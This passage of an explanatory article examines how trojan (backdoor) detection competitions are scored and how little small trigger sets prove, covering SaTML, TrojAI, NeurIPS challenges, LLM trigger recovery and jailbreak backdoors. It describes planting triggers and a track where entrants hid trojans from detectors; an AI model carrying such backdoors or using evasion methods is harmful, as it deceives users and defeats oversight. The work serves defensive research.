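The results show no sign that the natural feature trojans were harder to find, even though they work on far fewer images than the others. Elephant skin has an attack success rate of 100% and an average identification rate of 14%, while the fork has rates of 30.8% and 44%. Across the 12 public trojans, the correlation between the two rates is −0.56, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

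The negative correlation mostly reflects the difference between styles and natural objects, and the survey used pictures as options for one and words for the other, so it doesn't show that weak trojans are easier to find. But contestants also did best on the two weakest secret triggers, which involved no survey. All five named the spoon (24.2% attack success rate) and four named the chair (17.6%), while only three named the carrot (32.2%) and three the potted plant (40.0%).

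Identifying a trigger requires that a method reproduce it and that a person recognise it. Both steps are much easier for a spoon than for the texture of an elephant's skin.

Styles may have been difficult partly because many of the methods produce small patches, while a style covers the whole image. This doesn't fully explain the difficulty, because feature visualisation fills the whole image and TABOR was allowed to do so for styles, yet neither clearly succeeded.

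### Are patch and natural triggers discoverable?

In the competition's report, Casper and colleagues conclude that patch and natural feature trojans can be discovered but that style trojans "remain elusive". They add that multiple methods have helped people rediscover all the patch and natural triggers.

This conclusion combines results from different methods. None of the nine methods of 2023 exceeded 50% on all eight of the public patch and natural triggers, and neither did FEUD. RFLA-Perturb came closest, with six. Target CPPN exceeded 50% on the smiley, clownfish, green star, fork and apple, and RFLA-Gen did so on the strawberry, sandwich and donut, so these two methods cover all eight if only the better result is counted for each trigger. But when the two methods disagree, someone who doesn't yet know the trigger would have to run further tests on the network to choose between their candidates.

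Casper and colleagues report that no featured entry in the competition was at least as good as another in every respect, so even the winner did worse than each of its rivals in at least one respect.

To explain the results for styles, the organisers suggest that current techniques may be unable to bring out a stylistic trigger, or that these particular triggers may be too hard for survey participants to recognise even when a method does bring them out. The winning team has since worked on the problem and presented *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024) at a Korean data-mining conference in November 2024. Nobody seems to have published newer scores on the benchmark.

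## How much does a score on four triggers in one network prove?

FEUD's identification rate averages 63% on the four public natural triggers. Repeating the survey with 100 new people and the same images would probably give an average within a few points of 63%, but planting four new natural triggers and running FEUD on those could give almost any average.

The published error estimate covers only the choice of people. Casper and colleagues treat each identification rate as the result of 100 yes-or-no trials and give it a standard error of at most 0.05. The standard error is the typical gap between a measured rate and the rate that an unlimited number of participants would give. For a share p of n people, it is

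√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a proportion is largest at p = 0.5, where a survey of 100 people gives √(0.25/100) = 0.05. This bound is correct, but it only describes how precisely the survey measured FEUD's rate on the fork, not how FEUD would do on another trigger, such as a toothbrush.

### People and triggers as sources of chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of chance. Miller is writing about tests of language models and imagines the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of possible questions. With triggers in place of questions, and survey participants supplying the answers, the variance of an average score is

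(V + W/K) / n,

where n is the number of triggers, K is the number of people who answer about each trigger, V is the variance of the true rates from one trigger to another, and W is the average variance of one person's answer about a given trigger.

For FEUD's 12 published rates, V is about 0.136 and W about 0.123. With 100 people per trigger, W/K is 0.001, which is less than 1% of V. The standard error of FEUD's overall average is therefore 0.107, and asking a million people about each trigger would lower it only to 0.106. (The formula assumes that different people answer about each trigger. In fact the same 100 people answered every question, which adds a little uncertainty.)

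The design effect, a measure from survey research, puts this another way. It is the factor by which grouped answers inflate the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies it to AI benchmarks. For FEUD, each trigger is a group of 100 answers and ρ is about 0.53, so the design effect is about 53. The survey's 1,200 or so answers carry about as much information on new triggers as 23 independent answers would.

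### FEUD's average with triggers as the sample

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists FEUD's rates on the four natural triggers as 85%, 3%, 88% and 76%. Their standard deviation is 40 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 40/√4, or 20 points. The choice of participants alone would give a standard error of about 2 points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a handful of measurements, the usual procedure multiplies the standard error by a number from the t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. With four measurements that number is 3.18, and the interval runs from −1% to 127%. This covers every possible rate from 0% to 100%, so four triggers give essentially no information about FEUD's average on natural triggers in general.

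Using all 12 triggers gives a somewhat more precise estimate. The mean is 0.45, the standard error is 0.107 and the multiplier is 2.20, so the interval is 0.21 to 0.68, which includes the 49% that entrants had to beat. This calculation treats the differences between patches, styles and natural objects as chance, although the benchmark has four of each by design. Allowing for that reduces the standard error to 0.09 and narrows the interval to roughly 0.23 to 0.67, which still includes 49%.

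Comparing FEUD with a fixed mark of 49% is not quite right either, because that mark is also an average over the same 12 triggers. Miller recommends analysing the difference between two systems' scores on each question, since two systems tend to do well on the same questions. FEUD's average is 4 points below that of the nine methods combined. The paired standard error of this difference is 9 points, compared with 15 if the two scores came from separate sets of triggers, and the 95% interval is −24 to +16 points.

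FEUD scored lower than the combination overall only because of the apple trigger, on which FEUD scored 3% and the combination 94%. On the other 11 triggers, FEUD averaged 49% and the combination 45%, so replacing the apple with a different trigger could have reversed their order.

This also affects the competition's record. If the gap between RFLA-Gen2 and the combination varied as much from trigger to trigger, RFLA-Gen2 would have needed a lead of about 20 points to show that it works better on triggers of this kind in general. A one-point lead would still be enough to hold the record on these 12.

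### Are the triggers a random sample?

Psychologists ran into this problem long before AI researchers did. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A test that treats only the people as a sample can show that other people would also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but not that people read nouns faster in general, because these 20 nouns may happen to be easy ones. Clark named this mistake in the title of a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. "Fixed" means that the analysis treats the words as the only ones of interest.

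Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* used simulations to show that, in extreme cases, a test that allows for only one source of chance gives false positives at least ten times as often as it should. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between people and between items together. Wolsiefer notes that if an analysis of an implicit attitude test ignores the variation between items, its results extend to new people but only with exactly the same items.

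*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes mixed models for AI benchmarks. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. FEUD's 63% corresponds to benchmark accuracy, and treating it as an estimate of generalized accuracy gives the interval of −1% to 127%.

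Casper and colleagues picked the 12 triggers by hand for variety and easy recognition, and the natural ones also had to be things that their detector could find. The intervals for new triggers, however, are calculated as if the 12 were a random sample of some larger set. A hinge or an extension lead would probably be harder to identify than a donut, so the published rates may be too high for household objects in general, and confidence intervals don't account for that kind of error.

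Each trigger also came with only one target class and one list of wrong answers, so it is unclear what caused a given result. FEUD's failure on the apple trigger may be due to the trigger itself, to the target class "bucket", or to one unlucky run of the optimiser.

In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that researchers should stop pretending that their items are random samples and focus on why each item's result differs from the others. Simonsohn thinks five to ten well-chosen items are often plenty. One example is a published study with 20 pairs of stories about revealing someone's secret. The average effect was clear, but only 11 pairs showed a significant effect on their own.

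This is good advice for anyone who wants to improve FEUD. Its wrong caption for the apple points to a fault in the captioning stage or in the patch that stage was given, which a confidence interval would not have revealed. But anyone who wants to know how often FEUD would succeed on new triggers still needs a sample of more than four.

### Intervals for the secret triggers

The secret-trigger count needs a different calculation, because each answer is either right or wrong. The standard error formula fails for four correct answers out of four, because it gives √(1 × 0/4) = 0, as if the contestant were certain to name every future trigger. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models and found that intervals based on this formula are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value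 only 92.5% of the time.

An exact interval avoids the formula and gives the range of true success rates compatible with the result. If a contestant names each trigger correctly with probability r, the probability of getting all four right is r⁴. This falls to 2.5% at r = 0.40, so 0.40 is the lower limit. Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples.

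| Secret-trigger count | Contestants' methods | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | RFLA-Gen2, TextCAVs | 0.40 to 1 | 0.51 to 1 |
| 3 of 4 | FEUD, Prototype Generation | 0.19 to 0.99 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| 1 of 4 | SNAFUE | 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.05 to 0.70 |

A perfect score is therefore compatible with a method and user who would miss half of all new triggers. Strict marking would have left RFLA-Gen2 with two correct answers and an exact interval of 0.07 to 0.93.

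The intervals for the best and worst scores overlap, but a paired test is more sensitive because the contestants all faced the same triggers. RFLA-Gen2 and SNAFUE both led to the right answer for the spoon, so that trigger doesn't distinguish them. Only RFLA-Gen2 led to the right answer for the carrot, the chair and the potted plant. If the two were equally good, each of these three differences would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that all three tosses land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The same calculation applies if TextCAVs takes SNAFUE's place.

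With only four triggers, no difference between two contestants in this challenge could have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in a paired test. Even if one had named all four triggers and the other none, the p-value would have been 0.125. Reaching the threshold takes at least six triggers on which the two contestants differ.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that most statistical comparison tools are built for two systems, and extends them to larger groups that answer the same questions. For five contestants and four triggers, a simple shuffling test is enough. The contestants made five wrong guesses, two for the carrot, one for the chair and two for the potted plant. If we keep the number of errors for each trigger fixed and assign them to contestants at random, the errors are spread at least as unevenly as the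 real ones in 16% of the assignments. The results are therefore compatible with five equally good entries.

Pooling everybody's answers still leaves a sample of only four triggers. Treating the 15 correct guesses out of 20 as independent gives an exact interval of 0.51 to 0.91 for contestants in general. But the guesses aren't independent, because anything that makes the carrot hard makes it hard for everyone. With the four triggers as the sample, the interval is 0.45 to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes the general error of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of several, which the ecologist Hurlbert called pseudoreplication.

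### Sixteen trojans, one network

All 16 trojans also share one network and one round of fine-tuning, and the eight natural feature trojans depended on one detector as well. If a different learning rate had made one trojan fainter, it would have made most of the others fainter too. A method that happens to suit this network has an advantage on all 16.

The design effect shows how much this could matter, although nobody knows the right value of ρ. If a fifth of the variation in success lies between networks (ρ = 0.2), 16 trojans in one network have a design effect of 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 and give as much information as four independent trials. Spreading the same 16 over four networks would give as much information as ten.

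Qiu measured how much this kind of concentration increases the variation in scores, using a set of school maths problems in which many are variants of the same template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

A single source is the worst case because the data contain no information about how sources differ. Qiu also drew groups of 40 programming tasks from a public benchmark and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole software projects. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score, since there was only one project to resample. The trojan surveys have the same problem because they all used one network. We cannot estimate from their results how much the rates would change in another ResNet-50,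 let alone in a different kind of network.

A few more networks would help but would not make the usual error bars reliable. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard corrections for grouping need about 50 groups (here, networks). With 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

### Picking the best run or the best entry

Everything so far concerns a score chosen in advance. People mostly quote the best score, which is usually a little lucky.

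The paired comparison between FEUD and the combination gives a rough estimate of how much luck affects the scores. It implies that a method's average over 12 triggers moves by about 6 points, relative to other methods, depending on which triggers are in the benchmark. The highest of four equally good entries would therefore beat the group's true average by 6 or 7 points by chance, and the highest of nine by about 9 points. RFLA-Perturb, the best single method of 2023, scored 18 points above the average of the nine, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its lead. But we should expect it to score somewhat below 47% on a new set of triggers of the same difficulty.

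A perfect score on the secret triggers is even less remarkable when it is the best of five contestants' scores. The contestants as a group named 75% of the triggers. If each contestant had a 75% chance of naming each trigger, at least one would get a perfect score 85% of the time, and two or more would about half the time.

Selecting among runs isn't always a problem. RFLA-Gen2 ranks patches from several runs using only the network's confidence in the target class, so a user could do the same on any network without knowing the trigger. But choosing the run whose pictures look most like a fork requires knowing that the trigger is a fork. Even an honest contestant in the main challenge who tried 20 settings and kept the one with the clearest forks would have done a version of this.

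The TrojAI programme measured the effect of this kind of fitting on detectors, which estimate the probability that a network has a trojan. Its researchers combined detectors from several teams, fitted the combinations on one collection of networks and then scored them on another that no team had seen, using a loss that penalises confident wrong estimates. For the most complex type of combination, the loss changed by 60% on average between the two collections, compared with 13% for the best individual detector in each round. The final report attributes the difference to overfitting, meaning that the combinations had learned chance features of the networks used to fit them.

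The secret triggers offered some protection against such fitting, but anyone who scores a new method on this network now knows all 16 triggers. Finding every secret trigger would therefore mean much less today than it did in 2024.

### What four triggers can show

A small benchmark can still show that something is possible. 98% of participants recognised the fork in RFLA-Perturb's images, far more than guessing could produce. That one trigger is enough to conclude that the method can make a natural trigger visible to people who know nothing about neural networks.

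The perfect secret-trigger counts are also strong evidence of this kind. A contestant who guessed at random from COCO's 80 categories would name all four triggers about once in 41 million attempts. Even a contestant who had narrowed each trigger down to five candidates would name all four only once in 625 attempts. Whatever their methods, Nicolson and the team behind RFLA-Gen2 got real information about the triggers from the network. SNAFUE's single correct answer is weaker evidence, since random guessing would get at least one trigger right about 5% of the time.

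Casper and colleagues conclude from the competition that patch and natural feature trojans are "discoverable". Their conclusion is mostly a claim of this type, and the data support it. The data also show that FEUD does not always work, because it failed on the apple. But the fact that two teams found all four triggers does not establish that their methods find natural triggers in general, because that is a claim about a rate.

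### How many triggers would be enough?

To estimate a rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a benchmark needs about

n = (1.96 × SD / 0.10)²

independent triggers, where SD is the standard deviation of the results from trigger to trigger. For a secret-trigger count, where each trigger is right or wrong, the SD is 0.5 when the true rate is one half, and n is 96. If the true rate were 90%, about 35 triggers would do, but nobody can know that before running the test. For an identification rate that varies as much as FEUD's did on natural triggers, n is about 65, after a small allowance for having to estimate the SD.

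If we only want to know about COCO's 80 categories, the number of triggers required falls from 96 to 44, because testing half of a small population leaves less uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points in identification rate between two methods, we would need to run both on the same set of about 75 triggers, assuming their results differ as much as FEUD's and the combination's did.

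These numbers hold only if every trigger is an independent trial. If a fifth of the variation in results comes from differences between networks, matching the precision of 96 independent triggers takes 154 triggers when each network has four trojans, or 384 when each has 16.

The survey itself would not need more answers. The original design collected 1,200 by asking 100 people about each of 12 triggers, which measured each trigger's rate far more precisely than was needed to estimate the average. The organisers could instead plant 120 natural triggers, four in each of 30 networks, and show each of the 100 participants a different set of 12. Each trigger would get only ten answers, so its individual rate would be rough, but the average would be accurate to about 10 points, even with the assumed variation between networks.

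## How do other trojan-detection competitions score detectors?

Entrants in the SaTML competition on image classifiers knew that the network had trojans, so the scoring did not test for false alarms. A method that also generated convincing triggers for clean networks would have lost no points.

In other competitions, the task is to decide whether a network has a trojan at all. Entrants submit a detector that estimates the probability of a trojan. Because the test set includes clean networks, the organisers can measure the false-alarm rate, the share of clean networks that the detector flags. The detector doesn't have to name the trigger, and some detectors never look for one.

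### TrojAI's 19,264 networks

IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, started the largest programme of this kind, TrojAI, in 2020. TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own collection of networks. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team trained 19,264 networks and planted trojans in about half of them. The networks range from small malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The five rounds on detecting trojans in image classifiers used 6,479 of them.

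The test team usually split a collection into a training set, which it published, and test and holdout sets, which it kept on computers at NIST. Teams uploaded their detectors as sealed software packages, roughly one every 12 hours at most, and NIST ran them with no internet connection and posted the scores. The programme wanted detectors that work automatically, so it withheld the test networks because people could have solved some of them by hand, which SaTML's secret-trigger challenge allowed. The holdout set was for checking whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. Over time the test team made the training sets smaller, and some rounds supplied only one clean and one trojaned network.

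In the early rounds, the networks classified traffic signs that the team had pasted onto street scenes. Most triggers were coloured polygons, placed on the sign or in the background. Some worked on any sign and others on only one class. A polygon could also work only in a certain position, such as the bottom left of the sign, or only in a certain colour, such as red. The team also used "Instagram" triggers, image filters that changed the colours of the whole picture, for example to sepia. A network could have up to four triggers. In later rounds on object detectors, a patch on one zebra could make the network miss that zebra but still find the others.

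The test team edited all of these triggers into the pictures, so none was a natural feature. The nearest equivalent was in the text rounds, where some triggers were common idioms. People are less likely to notice an idiom than a string of random words, but a user may accidentally activate the trojan by typing the idiom, just as someone may by uploading a photograph with a fork in it.

### Cross-entropy and confident errors

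TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a network the probability q of having a trojan, its loss on that network is

−ln q if the network has a trojan, and −ln(1 − q) if it is clean.

The score is the average loss, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was 0.345.

Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. If the network is clean, an answer of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and an answer of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9, although both are equally wrong as yes-or-no answers. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of networks and always answers either 0.001 or 0.999. Its average loss is 0.05 × 6.91 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.346, which just misses the target. Clipping the answers to 0.05 and 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.20, although the detector is still wrong about the same networks.

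TrojAI's teams soon learned to do this. In a round on classifiers of malicious PDF files, one team restricted its detector's output to 0 or 0.92 and achieved the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147. Another submission separated trojaned from clean networks better but had a higher cross-entropy, 0.244. In the image round of September 2022, another team reduced its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 over 14 submissions, mostly by adjusting its probabilities.

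That work had some use, since someone deciding whether to use a network would like a score of "0.9" to mean a 90% chance that it is trojaned. But the programme learned little from it about progress in finding trojans, and it fitted the probabilities to collections in which half the networks are trojaned.

The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of trojaned networks that the detector flags against its false-alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change the area if their order stays the same. As the team in the September 2022 round reduced its loss by a quarter, its ROC-AUC rose only from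 0.959 to 0.966.

ROC-AUC leaves the choice of threshold to the user. A high value means that the detector ranks networks well, but it doesn't show how many clean networks the detector would flag in practice.

The programme's second phase also covered mitigation, which means removing a trojan without ruining the network. Its score, called fidelity, is

(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

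where ASR is the attack success rate. For a clean network the test team set the first factor to 1, so a method that damages clean networks loses points. In the 2024 image round, simply pruning weights scored 0.52, while a method that corrects the network's internal activations scored above 0.9.

### TrojAI's results by type of trigger

Many of the most successful detectors used trigger inversion. Like TABOR, they search for a pattern that forces the network to give a particular label, and treat an unusually easy search as a sign of a trojan. In the four image rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best of these detectors had ROC-AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93. In the final language-model round, in October 2024, every submission had an ROC-AUC below 0.6.

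Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can struggle with triggers that look like ordinary data. Both limitations make a fork hard to detect as a trigger.

Members of the test team also examined which networks the better detectors got wrong. They studied 96 detectors from six teams in the September 2022 image round. Filters that changed the whole picture were the easiest triggers to detect. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on trojaned networks without a filter trigger.

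In the SaTML survey, by contrast, the style trojans, which also change the whole picture, were the hardest to identify. This may be partly because a sepia filter is a much simpler change than a redrawing in elephant skin. The tasks also differ. A trigger that is hard to identify can still be easy to detect, because a detector can register that some global change has a suspiciously strong effect without anyone having to recognise what the change looks like.

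Detectors in other rounds had weaknesses that the overall scores didn't show. The table compares their accuracy on networks with one type of trigger to their accuracy on all other networks in the round, including clean ones. "Word1" and "NERPhrase" are the programme's labels for one type of word trigger and one type of phrase trigger.

| Round | Average ROC-AUC | Trigger type | Accuracy with this trigger | Accuracy on all other networks |
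|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.91 | Changes an object's label | 67% | 89% |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 0.90 | "Word1" | 47% | 90% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.88 | Phrase | 77% | 89% |
| Text summary, January 2022 | 0.88 | "NERPhrase" | 32% | 86% |

The analysts had excluded detectors with poor overall scores, but in the January 2022 round the remaining detectors still missed two thirds of the networks with NERPhrase triggers. These networks made up only about 4% of the evaluations, so the misses hardly affected the average.

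The accuracies depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a detector with low accuracy may still rank most of these networks above clean ones. The type of trigger may also not be the cause, because the networks differed in dozens of other ways. For the February 2021 image round, the analysts estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million networks, and they had around 300. Some of their findings also changed between rounds. Detectors had more trouble with low-accuracy networks in February 2021, but with high-accuracy networks in September 2022.

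### Did the detectors overfit?

The test team checked whether detectors worked beyond the round they were built for. It took the submissions to three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each on the networks from the other two. Detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly in the others. A team from Purdue and Rutgers improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August networks and tolerably on the December ones. SRI International's February 2021 detectors did well in that round but not on the earlier networks.

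All three rounds used image classifiers and triggers that the test team had edited in. If detectors often failed to transfer between such similar collections, we should not assume that they will transfer to natural features such as forks and chairs without testing them.

A second check compared each detector's results on the public training set with its results on the two hidden sets. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the public networks and poorly on the hidden ones, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The team's next submission did worse on the public set but better on both hidden sets, and it met the round's target. In the submissions the test team examined, results were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not learned much about the test networks by submitting repeatedly.

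### Nearly perfect detection, poor reconstruction

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a trojan-detection challenge in 2022 that scored several tasks separately. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe training thousands of networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. Each trigger was either a patch of random pixels or random noise blended into the whole image, so none was a natural feature. To make the trojans hard to detect, the organisers started from clean networks and trained the trojaned versions to stay similar to them.

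In the main detection track, half of the 3,000 networks had trojans. The winning team's ROC-AUC was 0.9998, compared with 0.737 for Neural Cleanse, the best existing method that the organisers ran as a baseline. In another track, entrants had to predict the target class of each trojan, knowing that every network had one. The winner was right 98.6% of the time.

Entrants in the trigger-synthesis track had to mark the trigger's location and shape. The score was intersection over union, the area the predicted and true shapes share divided by the area they cover together. All the triggers in this track were rectangles, and entrants didn't have to reproduce the pattern inside them, but the best score was only 28.4%. Even the best entrant could therefore locate triggers only roughly, although competitors could tell almost perfectly whether a network had a trojan.

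The detection score also reflects the training data entrants received, about 1,000 labelled networks with the same kinds of trigger as the test networks. With enough labelled networks, a detector can classify a network without running it on any pictures. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a linear classifier directly to the networks' weights, for both this challenge and TrojAI. Nobody has a comparable labelled collection of networks with natural feature trojans.

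In another track, entrants planted trojans and tried to get them past three existing detectors. Each trojan had to work on more than 97% of images with the trigger, a requirement the fork trojan would fail at 30.8%. The winner reduced the best detector's ROC-AUC to 0.493, which is no better than guessing. For the final round, the organisers planted trojans using another leading entry's method, and two teams still detected them with a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

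### A trigger that works may not be the one that was planted

The 2023 edition of the challenge moved to language models and to identifying triggers. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), entrants received a model that they knew contained thousands of trojans and had to find the text that triggered each harmful or unwanted output.

The organisers scored submissions on recall and reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). Recall measures how closely the submitted text resembles the planted trigger. REASR measures how often the submitted text produces the target output, whether or not it resembles the trigger. The ranking on CodaLab, which hosted the contest, used a combined score and broke ties by recall.

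Entrants did far better on REASR than on recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), by a former entrant, reports that many teams had a REASR close to 1. The best recall was only about 0.17, while random guesses scored 0.14 because short strings overlap by chance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), also by participants, found recall much harder than REASR. The models had many unintended triggers, and a search could find one of these more easily than a planted one.

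The two measures would give very different results for the fork trojan. A noisy patch that always produces "cicada" would have a REASR of 1, although it looks nothing like a fork. A fork, the correct answer, would have a REASR of about 0.31, because that is how often the trojan works. A score based on whether the answer works would therefore favour the wrong answer over the right one when a natural trigger is weakly planted. The SaTML survey avoids this problem by counting only recognition of the planted object.

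*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes another contest that used these two metrics, with models that write computer code. Entrants practised on five known triggers and then had to recover dozens of secret ones, each at most ten tokens (words or parts of words) long.

SaTML held a separate language-model contest in 2024. *Competition Report* (2024) covers the search for universal jailbreak backdoors, which are strings that make a model drop its safety training whatever the user's request. Lower scores were better. On one of the models, the planted string scored −7.1 and no string at all scored 2.5. The best entry, from a team called TML, scored −7.0, nearly matching the planted string even though the two shared only a few characters in the middle. The planted string was a meaningless series of characters, so this contest didn't involve natural features either.

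### The European Space Agency's trojan hunt

A more recent competition, the European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt, ran from May to August 2025 and became an official competition of SaTML 2026. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 217 teams took part. The networks forecast a spacecraft's telemetry, the measurements it sends to the ground. The organisers planted a trigger in each of 45 networks by adding a short pattern, such as a wave or a step, to three channels of data. When the pattern occurs in the input, the network forecasts that it will occur again.

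Entrants had to reconstruct each pattern of 225 numbers. The metric was the average error as a fraction of the pattern's range, with the error on each number capped at 1. The winner, AmbrosM, had an error of 0.044. Submitting all zeros gave 0.173, and only half of the teams did better. Such a score needs a baseline because an error of 0.17 sounds small, even though a blank answer achieves it.

The winning method began with 35 candidate shapes, on the assumption that people had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple, conspicuous ones. A contestant in the SaTML image competition could have made a similar guess about COCO's object categories. Such guesses are sensible in a contest but may not help against an attacker who chooses differently. The competition's triggers were artificial, but Kotowski and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the telemetry pattern of a real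 manoeuvre, which would be much closer to a natural trigger.

One of the 45 triggers was all zeros, so that network was in effect a test for false alarms. Every non-zero number an entrant submitted for it counted as the maximum error. The second-placed team set its answer for that network to zero by hand because its search kept failing to settle on a pattern.

None of the competitions in the next table used a natural feature as a trigger.

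| Competition | Task | Triggers | Metric | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, image round of September 2022 | Detect a trojan | Polygons, image filters | Cross-entropy, ROC-AUC | ROC-AUC of 0.966 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Detect a trojan | Random patches, blended noise | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Locate the trigger | Random patches | Intersection over union | 28.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Name the trigger | Text strings | Recall and REASR combined | Recall of about 0.17, REASR near 1 |
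| SaTML 2024, language models | Find a string that works | Text strings | Effect on the model's answers | −7.0 on one model (planted string: −7.1) |
| Trojan Horse Hunt 2025 | Reconstruct the trigger | Waves, steps and other shapes | Average error | 0.044 |

### How a pooled ROC-AUC hides a weak type

Suppose that a future competition adds natural triggers to the usual mixture and reports one ROC-AUC for all of them. Because ROC-AUC is an average over pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, it splits up neatly by type:

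ROC-AUC = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …,

where w₁ is the share of the trojaned networks that have the first type of trigger, A₁ is the ROC-AUC for those networks against all the clean ones, and so on.

If 10% of the trojaned networks have natural triggers, a detector that is perfect on all the others and guesses on these will score

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

This score is higher than the best trigger-inversion scores in TrojAI's early image rounds. A detector that scores 0.95 on every type would have the same pooled score, so a reader could not tell the two detectors apart from that score alone.

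A pooled ROC-AUC sets a minimum for the detector's ROC-AUC on each trojan type. If the pooled score is A and a type makes up a share w of the trojaned networks, the score for that type is at least 1 − (1 − A)/w. For w = 0.1, a pooled score of 0.95 gives a minimum of 0.5. A pooled score of 0.91 gives a minimum of 0.1, and a detector scoring that low on natural trojans would nearly always rate networks containing them as less suspicious than clean ones. To guarantee 0.9 on a type with a 10% share, the pooled score has to reach 0.99. TrojAI's image rounds had no natural triggers, so w is zero and their scores set no minimum for natural trojans.

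Organisers can avoid the problem by publishing a separate ROC-AUC for each type. This takes little extra work if they have recorded the type of every trigger, as TrojAI did. They should also choose one threshold for all types, because a user doesn't know in advance which type to expect. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean networks, the detector in the example catches every patch and filter trojan but only 5% of the natural ones, which gives a pooled detection rate of 90.5%.

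Each type also needs enough networks. For a detector that is only guessing, the standard error of the ROC-AUC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

with m trojaned and n clean networks. TrojAI's September 2022 test set had 216 networks, of which about 108 were trojaned. If 11 of those had natural triggers, the standard error for that type would be 0.09, and a guessing detector could easily score anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. Reducing the margin to 0.05 either way takes about 250 networks with natural trojans and 250 clean ones. The trojans should also use many different objects, not just forks.

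The clean networks have to match the trojaned ones in architecture and training data. If all the natural trojans were in networks trained on ImageNet and most of the clean networks were trained on traffic signs, a detector could score well just by identifying which data a network was trained on.

TrojAI's simpler networks each took 5 to 10 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, training 250 networks with natural trojans would take 1,250 to 2,500 hours on the same processor, a small addition to a programme that trained more than 19,000 networks.

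## Can a detector tell a planted natural trigger from a flaw the network learned by itself?

A network trained on ordinary photographs learns to associate forks with food. The benchmark network also learned to associate forks with cicadas in the same way, by fitting the labels on photographs that contained forks, but somebody chose that association on purpose. A detector can't see this intent in the network, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as how strong the association is or how well it fits the rest of the class.

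### Triggers as ordinary features

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers in the training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this works only if we can describe what clean data look like, and nobody has such a description for photographs. Without one, they say, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already in the data.

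In one example, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". A network trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Every label was correct and the pictures were fairly realistic, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network answer "tennis ball", even though nobody altered its training data.

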